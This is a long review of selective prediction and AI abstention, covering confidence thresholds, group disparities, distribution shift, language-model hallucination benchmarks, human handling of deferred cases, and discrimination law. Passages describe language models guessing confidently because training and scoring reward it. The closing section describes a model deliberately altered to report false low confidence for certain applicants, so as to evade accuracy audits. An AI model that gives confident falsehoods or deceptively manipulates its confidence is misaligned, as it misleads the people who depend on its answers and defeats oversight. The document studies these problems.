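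But they think better alternatives often exist. A college could admit students by lottery from among those who meet a minimum standard, and so openly acknowledge that it cannot predict success well. Courts could send defendants reminders of their hearings, which reduce missed appearances without predicting anything. Officials can also use predictions to design simple categories. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave priority to older people because age strongly predicted death, and to health workers partly in recognition of the risks they had taken. People could understand these rules, argue about them and plan around them. But the simple rules may have saved fewer lives. Narayanan cites a study arguing that vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved vastly more.

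A fair test would therefore compare the model with the process it would replace and with any simpler reform, and would require reasons for each. The institution should still bear the burden of justification, because it has the records and chooses the process.

### Withdrawing AI from a class of decisions

An organization can also decide in advance that its staff should make certain decisions without AI. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) calls this algorithmic resignation. It includes ordinary abstention, but it can also depend on the user's expertise, the law or professional rules. A law firm might let its lawyers use a chatbot for internal research but not for advice to clients. A hospital might show predictions to junior doctors and withhold them from senior ones.

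The organization builds these limits into the software instead of relying on staff to remember a policy. It can block the output or, if that seems too strict, show a warning that recommends manual review. Bhatt and Sargeant prefer such limits to nominal human oversight because people can become complacent when a system does part of the work. Withdrawing AI can also help an organization comply with the GDPR, under which a decision may count as solely automated if the person involved has no real influence over it.

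A withdrawal applies to every case in the class, unlike a confidence threshold. A strict version of the right to be an exception would require the benefits office to bar its system from refusing claims. The man in the new job would then see a caseworker, however confident the model was.

The weakness is that the organization decides when to withdraw its system. Bhatt and Sargeant argue that selective use of AI can save money by preventing costly errors, though they recognise that managers and employees may have other incentives. But Robodebt's projected savings were to come mainly from recovering debts from claimants, who also suffered most of the harm from errors. An agency in that position is unlikely to withdraw its system unless someone outside the agency can force it to.

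Oregon withdrew its child-welfare screening tool in 2022, after critics publicised racial disparities in Allegheny County's tool. Oregon's hotline workers still had to choose which families to investigate, and the withdrawal did not in itself give them a better way to choose.

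## Whether low confidence finds the errors

Abstention prevents mistakes only if the system's confidence is low when it is about to make one. Supporters of abstention expect this to happen often enough to be useful, and on average they are right, because more confident predictions tend to be more accurate across a wide range of applications. Critics expect it to fail for the people most at risk, and an average can hide a group for whom more confident predictions are less accurate.

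### Patients without chest tubes

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, looked for such groups in five datasets. In one, the model has to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, from chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect tubes instead of fluid. It then does well on patients already being treated and badly on patients with fluid but no tube. Mistakes about the untreated patients matter most because these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

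Each dataset has a spurious correlation of this kind. The researchers grouped the cases by the correct label and the misleading attribute, so patients with fluid and no support device formed one group. They trained standard neural networks without giving them the group labels, then raised the confidence threshold step by step. The last column below shows what happened to the group that had the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

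| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Worst group's accuracy as abstention increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rose, then fell |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Pleural effusion | Support device | Rose, then fell |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
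| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, however, the network's more confident predictions about photos in the worst group were more likely to be wrong. On MultiNLI, abstention helped every group, but not equally. When the system answered half of the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the next worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

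Jones and colleagues also compared each system with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads its abstentions without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than the imaginary ones for the worst group. A different way of computing confidence gave similar results.

### Why more abstention can lower accuracy

The explanation uses a quantity called the margin. A prediction's margin is its confidence if the prediction is correct, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Here confidence is half the log-odds of the predicted answer, so a coin flip scores 0. With a threshold of *τ*, the system abstains on every case whose margin lies between −*τ* and *τ*, which gives

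accuracy = P(margin ≥ *τ*) / [P(margin ≥ *τ*) + P(margin ≤ −*τ*)].

Raising the confidence threshold removes the less confident answers and leaves the more confident ones, both correct and incorrect. If a group has more confident errors than confident correct answers, its accuracy on the remaining cases can fall as the threshold rises.

Suppose the margins of 90 per cent of claimants follow a bell curve centred at 1, and those of the other 10 per cent follow a bell curve centred at −0.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

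| Confidence threshold, as a probability | Coverage | Average accuracy | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| 73% | 74.8% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 24.1% |
| 88% | 50.8% | 89.9% | 95.6% | 17.8% |

An office that looked only at the average would conclude that abstention was working well.

Jones and colleagues prove a general version for margins whose distribution is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, which bell curves satisfy. Under these conditions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy for a group that is at least 50 per cent accurate without abstention, and never improves it for a group that starts below 50 per cent. The worst groups in the X-ray and waterbird data started above 50 per cent, but the theorem does not cover them because their margins were lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors.

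A group whose accuracy starts above 50 per cent can still fall further behind. Suppose the error rate is 30 per cent in the worst group and 5 per cent elsewhere. Borderline cases would have to be at least six times as common in the worst group as elsewhere for it to do as well as it would under the imaginary system at every threshold. Groups rarely met this kind of condition in the researchers' simulations.

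### Training for equal accuracy

If unequal accuracy causes the problem, developers can try to make accuracy more equal before they set a threshold. Jones and colleagues retrained their networks with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss over all cases. The groups then had similar accuracy, and raising the threshold improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. It improved about as fast as under the imaginary system, although small gaps remained for the waterbirds and the X-rays.

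This is encouraging for abstention, since a threshold worked much better once the model had changed. But the method requires a group label for each training case, so someone has to suspect that the network is relying on chest tubes and then record which patients have them. Equal accuracy across groups is not strictly enough either, because the result depends on the whole distribution of margins. In these experiments, training happened to make those distributions similar too.

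### Five sources of the gap

Even when no group is neglected, real systems fall short of an ideal one that gives every error lower confidence than every correct answer. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this gap at each level of coverage as the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. In the earlier example, a model was right on 91 per cent of 1,000 claims and made 21 errors on its 700 most confident answers. The ideal system would have made none, so the gap at 70 per cent coverage is 3 percentage points.

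They prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

gap ≤ noise + limited capacity + ranking error + sampling error + practical flaws.

| Source | What it would mean in the benefits office | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Claims with the same features have different outcomes | Repeated labels and training that tolerates label errors |
| Limited capacity | The model is too simple for the pattern | A larger model |
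| Ranking error | Some weak predictions get higher confidence than sound ones | Several models combined, or a separate model that scores confidence |
| Sampling error | The office sets its threshold from too few past claims | More labelled claims |
| Practical flaws | Training stopped short of the best solution, or new claims differ from old ones | Better training, or methods that adapt to new data |

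The experiments varied these sources separately. On an artificial task with two overlapping clouds of points, the accuracy curve fell as the overlap increased. It also fell on real photographs when the researchers selected those whose labels people disagreed about most. Larger networks came closer to the ideal on two photograph collections, one of everyday objects and one of cars.

Better calibration helped much less than many developers would expect. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged, because a correction that preserves the order of the cases also preserves which 70 per cent the system answers. With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can change the order slightly, but Rabanser and Papernot found that this made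 little difference. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because the networks can disagree about a case on which one of them is confidently wrong.

A developer can test for ranking error by training a second model to predict when the first one will be wrong. If the second model finds errors better than the first model's own confidence does, a better confidence score could expose more of them. If no such model can be found, the confidence ranking is already close to the best possible.

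The five terms give an upper limit, but they don't measure exactly how much each cause contributes. For example, a larger network may reduce both the capacity term and the ranking error.

### When the cases change

The guarantees for thresholds assume that new cases resemble old ones. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, describe two ways this assumption can fail. The right answer may be missing from the model's list of possible answers, as when a patient has a disease that was not in the training data. The input may also look different even though the right answer is on the list, as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

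Researchers found an easily fixed weakness in common confidence scores. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a positive constant changes none of its predictions, but it can change which cases rank as most confident. They instead used the margin between the two highest raw scores, which ranked errors more reliably, even when the data shifted moderately.

More severe shifts are harder to deal with. Rabanser and Papernot corrupted photographs with increasing severity and found that accuracy fell further below the ideal at each step. The gap also grew when they tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geospatial images, found that confidence tracked correctness on clean images but was no longer a reliable basis for deferral after a shift. Under strong drift, the 15 models made confident errors on an average of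 9.9 per cent of test samples. The rate was 14 per cent for models pretrained on images of the Earth and 6 per cent for models pretrained on ordinary photographs, so specialised training did not protect against these errors.

Whether abstention still works after conditions change depends partly on what the confidence score measures. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studied systems that rank options, such as film recommenders and queues for medical triage. Doku distinguishes missing data, as with a new user, from missing context, as when people's tastes have changed since the model learned them. The table shows the average size of the error in predicted film ratings. For new users, the confidence score was based on the number of ratings each film had. For later ratings, Doku compared a score based on rating counts with one based on agreement among five models.

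| Share of predictions withheld | New users | Later ratings, using rating counts | Later ratings, using agreement among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

Abstention steadily improved the predictions for new users. For later ratings, the count-based score helped at first and then made the results worse than no abstention. A long history gives the model plenty of data about a person, but the data may no longer be true. Agreement among models worked much better, though not perfectly.

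In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, a system that assigned patients to 12 care pathways was right 34.8 per cent of the time overall. Accuracy rose at every confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.6 it reached 86 per cent, but the system answered only 8 per cent of cases. An algorithm had derived the pathways from the records, so a correct assignment does not show that the care suited the patient.

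Doku recommends sorting recent cases by confidence and checking whether accuracy ever falls as confidence rises. In online advertising data, this check revealed a hand-made score whose low-confidence group was more accurate than its medium-confidence group. Replacing the score with a model trained on the same features removed the problem. The benefits office could run the same check once it knows the outcomes of its recent claims.

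### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by replying that it does not know, or a separate program can withhold the model's answer when confidence is low. Ordinary training and testing discourage models from saying they do not know. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

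In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that errors arise even if the training text contains none. A model can learn grammar from repetition, but a fact that appears only once gives it no pattern to learn from. Later training is supposed to correct these errors, but accuracy scores reward guesses instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they argue that this is why confident falsehoods persist, and call for new scoring on the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards.

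*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited tests that give no credit for uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Even so, guessing is avoidable because a model can always abstain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

### Whether newer models abstain when they should

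*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, such as those with false premises or missing details. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training models to reason at length made abstention 24 per cent worse on average.

Later models have improved on factual questions. The AA-Omniscience test gives a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. The first row below uses figures from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the others are calculated from accuracy and net scores that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has published since.

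| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version on which most models score lower. Wrong answers have fallen by about three-quarters since GPT-5, but the share of questions with a partial answer or none has also fallen, from 12 to 9 per cent. The improvement therefore comes from more correct answers, not from more abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right.

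By contrast, the Carbon and Argon versions of Gemini 4 give wrong answers on only 4 per cent of the questions they do not get right, the lowest rate on the test. A low rate proves little by itself, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is close behind at 8 per cent. Gemini 4 is also outside the top three on net score, so it gets at most about 65 per cent of the questions right.

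Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Suppose a cautious model gets 60 per cent of questions right and errs on 4 per cent of the rest, or 1.6 per cent of all questions. With a penalty of one point per error, its net score is about 58, below Claude Fable 5.2's 67. With a penalty of five points, the cautious model would score 52 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 19.

The models studied so far still have difficulty with questions that have no right answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from clinical multiple-choice questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. The best model, GPT-4o, chose that option 38 per cent of the time, and wrong answers often came with high confidence. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models instructions for a robot. They abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases when the object was missing, but in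 only 2.6 per cent when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size had little effect on abstention, and more reasoning reduced it. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are now well behind the best models, so these rates may be out of date.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered, than versions trained only to follow instructions. Rewarding shorter reasoning helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal states of reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer an unsolvable one. A separate program that reads those states could therefore catch some errors that aren't apparent from the written answer.

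### Training a model to abstain, or adding a threshold

Changing the reward used in training changes a model's behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for a correct answer. The model then abstained on 55.2 per cent of one set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent, though it was still wrong on most of the questions it answered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

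A model can also learn to decide, before trying a question, whether to hand it to a stronger system. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether they could solve a problem. With reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices, one small model chose correctly on 87.8 per cent of maths problems. Models trained this way kept their ability to solve problems, whereas those trained to copy the correct choice kept only about a third of their original maths performance on average.

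Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, ask whether such training teaches a model when to abstain. They compared a trained model with an untrained one whose low-confidence answers were withheld by an external threshold, set so that both models answered the same share of questions. With a simple confidence score, 59 per cent of the withheld answers would have been wrong. A score that samples several answers and measures whether they agree in meaning raised this to 85 per cent. The comparable figure for the trained model was 84 per cent. The trained model's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

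Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added an outside threshold. At the same coverage, their error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than with the best of three abstention-training methods, though that method did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. An office whose costs change can also adjust an outside threshold. The coverage of the abstention-trained model barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards.

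Stating the threshold in the prompt is a poor substitute. A scoring rule can subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than if they had abstained on everything. According to the paper, merely mentioning "I abstain" as a permitted reply can raise abstention, so a higher abstention rate does not show that a model is following the rule.

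Good results on one set of questions may not carry over to others, so an institution would have to test its threshold on its own cases. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a study of Qwen3-14B, distinguishes better selection of answers from reliable abstention across datasets.

### Errors that no score can expose

For the confident errors on X-rays, shifted images and factual questions, the recorded label contradicts the model's answer, so a developer with enough labelled cases can find the errors and build a better score. For instance, a second model trained on the X-ray network's mistakes could learn that the network is less reliable for patients without tubes.

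The man in the new job differs because he does fail the housing check, as the model predicts. A second model trained to find the first one's errors would classify his refusal as correct. Retraining for equal accuracy across groups would not help him either, since the model is already accurate about people in new jobs. Even the ideal classifier in Rabanser and Papernot's analysis would rank his refusal among its safest answers, because they use the recorded label to define the gap they measure.

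The model is confident about the man because the inspectors keep making the same mistake about the same kind of person. If their mistakes were random, similar claims would have different results, the model's confidence would fall, and more claims would go to a caseworker.

### What would settle the question

An institution can test directly whether low confidence finds its own errors. The benefits office could draw a random sample of its confident automatic decisions and have investigators establish who was entitled to support. Reviewing only the claims the system defers would not reveal errors in the decisions it automates. The investigators should not see the model's answer or rely on the inspection that produced the original labels. They could instead phone the claimants and ask for payslips.

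The office could then calculate two error rates for the same decisions, one against the recorded label and one against actual entitlement. If both were low in every group, supporters of abstention would have good evidence that the threshold works there. If the error rate were low against the label but high against entitlement, the result would support the critics, and no adjustment to the confidence score would fix the problem.

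The sample has to be fairly large. If investigators found no errors in 300 decisions, the office could be 95 per cent sure that the true error rate was below about 1 per cent. But a group that made up a tenth of the sample would contribute only 30 decisions, and its error rate could still be almost 10 per cent. The office should therefore sample small groups separately, and repeat the sampling when the benefit rules or the economy change.

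The studies of thresholds and language models described here measured errors against existing labels or answer keys, so they cannot provide the second error rate. The study of the healthcare cost algorithm came closer because it also included a separate measure of patients' health.

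## Whether people handle the passed-on cases well, and who bears the cost

Even a threshold that caught every case the system would get wrong would only pass those cases to a person. Supporters of abstention expect people to decide them at least as well as they would have without the system. Critics doubt this, and add that a harmful rule does much of its damage in cases where the system is confident, which may never reach a person.

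Developers usually assess such systems from old records in which people and the model judged the same cases. They calculate how accurate the two would have been together if the person had taken over whenever the model abstained. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that a deferral rate alone does not show what happens to the deferred cases. Old records can show how well people would handle those cases only if people decide a case the same way whether or not they know a machine has declined it. Learning to defer often depends on the same assumption.

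### Clinicians who knew that the model had abstained

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician worked through nine written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these or none, so each case required three diagnoses and three treatment decisions.

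The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, they could see a model's scores for the three conditions. Three of those six cases contained at least one prediction that the researchers classed as harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One randomly chosen group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each harmful prediction. This second group first had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

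The table covers only the predictions classed as harmful. The treatment figures come from a later version of the paper, whose estimates differ slightly from those in the first version.

| | Clinicians alone | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, as a share of conditions present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
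| Missed treatments, as a share of treatments needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments, as a share of treatments not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when clinicians saw wrong predictions. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Withholding the predictions recovered most of the loss in diagnosis but less than half of the loss in treatment.

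Abstention also changed the kind of mistake that clinicians made. They missed 46 per cent of diagnoses when the model abstained, compared with 39 per cent when they worked alone, and 42 per cent of treatments, compared with 31 per cent. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. Clinicians missed about as many treatments when the model withheld its wrong predictions as when it showed them. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating this condition may do more harm than overtreating it.

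The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken the model's abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, despite the earlier check. False diagnoses fell from 27 per cent to 21 per cent, slightly below the unaided level, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians also always saw the unaided cases first, so tiredness may account for part of the rise in missed treatments.

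Experience with decision support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and, to imitate an imperfect system, a few correct ones, which made up about 11 per cent of those withheld. The study therefore tests how people react to abstention, not how well any real method chooses when to abstain.

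A real method would still show clinicians some wrong predictions. If it withheld half of them and clinicians reacted in the same way, their diagnostic accuracy on the cases the model got wrong would be about 60 per cent, compared with 66 per cent when they worked alone. It would also hide more of the correct predictions, which raised diagnostic accuracy from 80 per cent to about 85 per cent when clinicians saw them.

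### When a deferral notice helped

An earlier experiment found that telling people a model had deferred could improve their judgement. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, which the researchers chose so that its predictions were right for exactly half of them.

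Each participant saw some photographs with no message, some with a notice that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with no message and 61.9 per cent with the notice alone. The reported averages imply about 56 per cent with the prediction alone and 59 per cent with both. Bondi and colleagues think people took the notice as a sign that a photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

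Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by 5.1. Photographs that people found difficult tended to be difficult for the model too, so the model was likely to be wrong where people were least sure and most easily swayed.

The two experiments differ in how much of a machine answer people still have after a deferral, which could explain their results. Each photograph involves only one question, so a deferral leaves the viewer with no machine answer. A clinician who gets scores for two conditions and a deferral on the third has a partial answer, and may treat it as complete. The benefits office is closer to the photograph experiment if its system abstains on whole claims, and closer to the hospital one if the system confirms a claimant's rent and household size but abstains on income.

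### Child-welfare workers and extreme scores

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied what people do at work, which experiments with written cases cannot show. Their paper, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of child maltreatment and decided which to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter care outside the home within two years. Workers were supposed to discuss each report before looking at its score.

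Workers mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but usually as confirmation. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's view. When a score did not match, workers generally explained it away, for instance by saying that the tool relied too heavily on a family's history. Only two decisions changed, both after high scores, and there was no significant association between score and decision across all the reports.

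An extreme score can reflect an uncertain prediction. A score of 20 meant a 35 per cent chance of placement, so the yes-or-no prediction was that the child would stay at home, with 65 per cent confidence. A score below 9 meant a chance of less than 5 per cent, so confidence in the same prediction was above 95 per cent. A confidence threshold of 80 per cent would have withheld the 20 that changed one team's decision and shown the low scores that teams accepted without discussion.

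A low score can also be wrong. Workers expected low scores for families with no history, because the tool used past records and not the new report. A child in serious danger could have a score of 1. In Douglas County the team would already have read the report before seeing the score, and one worker said that a child's injury would have led to an investigation whatever the family's history. Reading the report first gives some protection against confident errors, but much less if the team misjudges the case in the same way as the model, because the team stops discussing a case once it agrees with the score.

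The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were watching. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where scores had more influence. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk but changed little for the others. It also reduced later maltreatment referrals, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Staff in both counties responded most to high scores, so a wrongly high score may be the error most likely to change a decision.

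### Confident cases that nobody reviews

In a fully automated system, people do not see the confident cases. The model in the Serengeti study deferred on 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. It was right on 57.7 per cent of the deferred photographs, which leaves roughly 550 errors, and on 97.8 per cent of the rest, which leaves roughly 3,300. A perfect reviewer of the deferred photographs would have corrected only about one in seven of the model's errors.

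This may be a good trade-off for wildlife photographs. The researchers estimated that people would spend at most 3 hours a month on the deferred photographs, compared with 302 hours on the full set. It is a worse trade-off if each undetected error makes someone lose their housing support.

When the model only advises, a person still sees the confident cases, but abstention may affect how closely that person examines them. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal finance problems. The AI advised one group on every problem. It told the other group that it would advise when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two randomly chosen problems. Both groups then received equally good advice on the last two problems.

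Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance of that advice was 38 per cent if the AI had always advised and 53 per cent if it had sometimes abstained. Among the others, it was 73 per cent and 68 per cent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Abstention also seemed to reduce mental effort for those who rated their skills highly, since they no longer had to weigh the AI's advice on every problem.

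All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. Wolczynski and colleagues did not test what happens when the remaining advice contains a confident mistake. An experienced caseworker who comes to believe that the system gives advice only when it is well founded may be less inclined to question a refusal with a confidence of 0.97. Sargeant and colleagues warn that people may rubber-stamp the confident predictions and focus on the uncertain ones.

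The benefits office could reduce this danger by mixing some unmarked claims that the model is confident about with the deferred ones. Caseworkers would have to decide each claim before seeing the model's answer, as the teams in Douglas County did.

### Time and workload

Reviewers need time to do better than the model. The teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, ranging from 1 to 40. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and a caseworker needs 12 minutes for each deferred claim. At 70 per cent coverage, the 300 deferred claims take 60 hours. If the office adopts a stricter error limit, its automatic decisions become safer, but if coverage falls to 40 per cent, the 600 deferred claims take 120 hours. Without more staff, caseworkers have to rush, with only 6 minutes for each claim.

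*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on US child-protection records from 2010 to 2023, argues that workers under time pressure fall back on the algorithm's recommendation. It finds that agencies that adopted screening algorithms did not investigate more cases, and that the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper interprets this as a loss of skill and capacity in the agencies. However, the outcome data do not show that workers deferred, and in the transcripts from Douglas County, workers mostly kept to their own view. The county's structured meetings may have helped them do so.

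The result can also depend on who picks up the case. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that senior workers on a child-abuse hotline were far more likely than junior workers to send a report for investigation, even when the risk score and other recorded details were the same. An average error rate for caseworkers can therefore hide large differences between them. A claimant whose file goes to an unusually strict caseworker could be worse off than if the system had decided.

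### Two tracks

Abstention creates what Sargeant and colleagues call a two-track process, in which some people receive a decision made with the model's help and others receive one from a person working alone. The split matters more because groups with little or poor data tend to have more uncertain cases. Past discrimination in lending, for example, can leave people with short or patchy credit histories. Their applications then go to manual review more often, take longer, and depend more on the individual loan officer.

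In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 housing claimants have thin records. The system defers 60 per cent of their claims and 20 per cent of everyone else's. Reviewing a deferred claim takes six weeks, while automatic decisions are immediate.

| | Thin records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 100 | 900 |
| Deferred claims | 60 | 180 |
| Average wait | 3.6 weeks | 1.2 weeks |

People with thin records are a tenth of the claimants but a quarter of the queue. On average they wait three times as long as other claimants, even if the caseworkers decide every claim correctly. Measures such as selective risk and total error do not include this delay, and Chow's rule includes it only if the office counts claimants' waiting time in the penalty it assigns to a review.

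Human review can still be better than an automated decision, even though it is slower. The man in the new job lost his support because the system's confidence was too high for his case to be passed to a person. In criminal sentencing, Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that whether a decision made without the model helps or harms the defendant depends on the judge.

### Showing the prediction with a warning

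They propose an alternative called selective friction. The decision-maker always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag appears if the model is uncertain. A caseworker would see that the woman's claim scored 0.64 and that this score deserves extra care.

The argument for this is partly legal. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a rule can amount to indirect discrimination if it applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The institution can defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues apply this test to abstention in three steps:

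1. An uncertainty threshold is a rule that applies to everyone.
2. If it sends a protected group into a slower and less consistent process more often, that is a particular disadvantage.
3. Preventing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the institution must show that abstention prevents them and that no less discriminatory method would do.

The third step is the hardest for an institution to satisfy because the institution could instead recalibrate the model, set different thresholds for different groups, or show a warning. A warning keeps everyone in the same process and keeps the information in the prediction. A warning could still be unlawful if it led staff to refuse more people from a protected group, but the researchers think it has the stronger defence. They consider direct discrimination an unlikely charge against either method, since uncertainty has many causes and is not a close enough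 stand-in for race or sex. They know of no earlier analysis of these methods under UK law, so their conclusions are predictions about how courts would reason.

Sargeant and colleagues say they do not know whether friction leads to better decisions. They worry most that a lender will see the flag and refuse a loan that the model leaned towards approving. They cite evidence that most human overrides of algorithms are either no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage. They are also sceptical of the written warnings that Wisconsin's supreme court required with COMPAS scores after the Loomis case, because a judge who has seen a score tends to stay close to it.

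The Serengeti experiment offers some evidence against friction, since people did about 3 points worse with both the notice and the prediction than with the notice alone. But the predictions in that experiment were no better than coin flips. Using the gain of 5.1 points from a correct prediction and the loss of 8.7 points from a wrong one, showing predictions would pay off once the model was right on more than about 63 per cent of the deferred cases:

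5.1*r* > 8.7(1 − *r*), so *r* > 0.63,

where *r* is the share of deferred cases on which the model is right. The exact figure belongs to those photographs and those participants, who saw these predictions without a warning. It does suggest that an office should not choose between withholding and warning on legal grounds alone. A prediction that is right 75 per cent of the time may be worth showing even if one that is right 55 per cent of the time is not.

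### Manufactured uncertainty

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an institution could fake uncertainty. A regulator might notice if a lender openly refused applicants it wanted to avoid. The lender could instead alter its model to report low confidence for those applicants, then put them through a long review with burdensome requirements until many give up. It would appear cautious and have few refusals on record.

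An accuracy audit would not expose this, because the altered model can still make the right predictions. In one experiment on credit data, researchers lowered a model's confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans. Overall accuracy stayed at about 92 per cent.

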